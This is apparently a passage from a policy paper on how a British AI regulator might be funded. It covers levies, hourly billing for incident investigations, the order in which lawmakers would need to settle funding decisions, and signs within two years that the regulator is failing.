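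Who should pay for investigating an incident may change as the investigation proceeds. At first nobody may know whose model was involved, so the levy or a grant has to pay for a standing team. The government has chosen public money for its new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. The unit gets £40 million in the 2026 Budget, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. Once investigators trace an incident to a developer, the regulator could bill that developer for the hours spent and return the money to the levy. Billing should stop when prosecutors take over, as it does at HSE.

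### The order of decisions

Someone drafting the law would need to decide these points in roughly this order, because the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

1. Which training runs and releases need approval, and what the regulator can do about runs abroad.
2. Which tasks the regulator must perform, including research and incident response, and how many specialists and how much computing they need.
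3. What it may pay those specialists, and whether it can spend its fees without fresh approval each year.
4. Which tasks taxpayers will fund, and what stops a later government from shifting them onto fees or dropping them.
5. Which developers pay, including the treatment of corporate groups, open-weight models and companies with little revenue.
6. How to measure revenue, how to share out the levy, and which work to charge by the hour, all set out in the statute or in rules that Parliament has approved.
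7. Who pays for the first year, and when the levy begins.
8. How large a reserve to keep, and who covers a shortfall if a developer pauses, leaves or loses its permission.
9. Who approves the rates and sets review deadlines, with developers able to comment but not to veto.

A pay limit that left half the assessors' posts empty would matter more to safety than a dispute over shares of £60 million. Ministers may still be tempted to start with the fifth or sixth decision, because developers will lobby hardest about their bills.

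Two years would be too short to judge whether the regulator had prevented a disaster, but long enough for some failures to show:

- After a year of collecting fees, it has filled fewer than half of its 120 specialist posts, or after two years a quarter are still vacant.
- More than a tenth of its specialists leave in a year, mostly for the five developers.
- Assessors ask for expensive tests and managers refuse them to stay within budget.
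- Research staff spend most of their time clearing overdue cases.
- The regulator draws on its reserve to pay salaries in a year when developers have submitted as many cases as expected.
- Developers train several models just below the legal threshold, or release new ones everywhere except Britain.
- Disputes over revenue hold up more than a month's income.
- In 40 decisions, it has never refused a case, sent one back or imposed a condition that made a developer change its plans.

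A run of approvals could also mean that developers submitted good cases or dropped bad plans after early discussions. The regulator should be able to tell which from its records, provided it wrote down what each developer first proposed.
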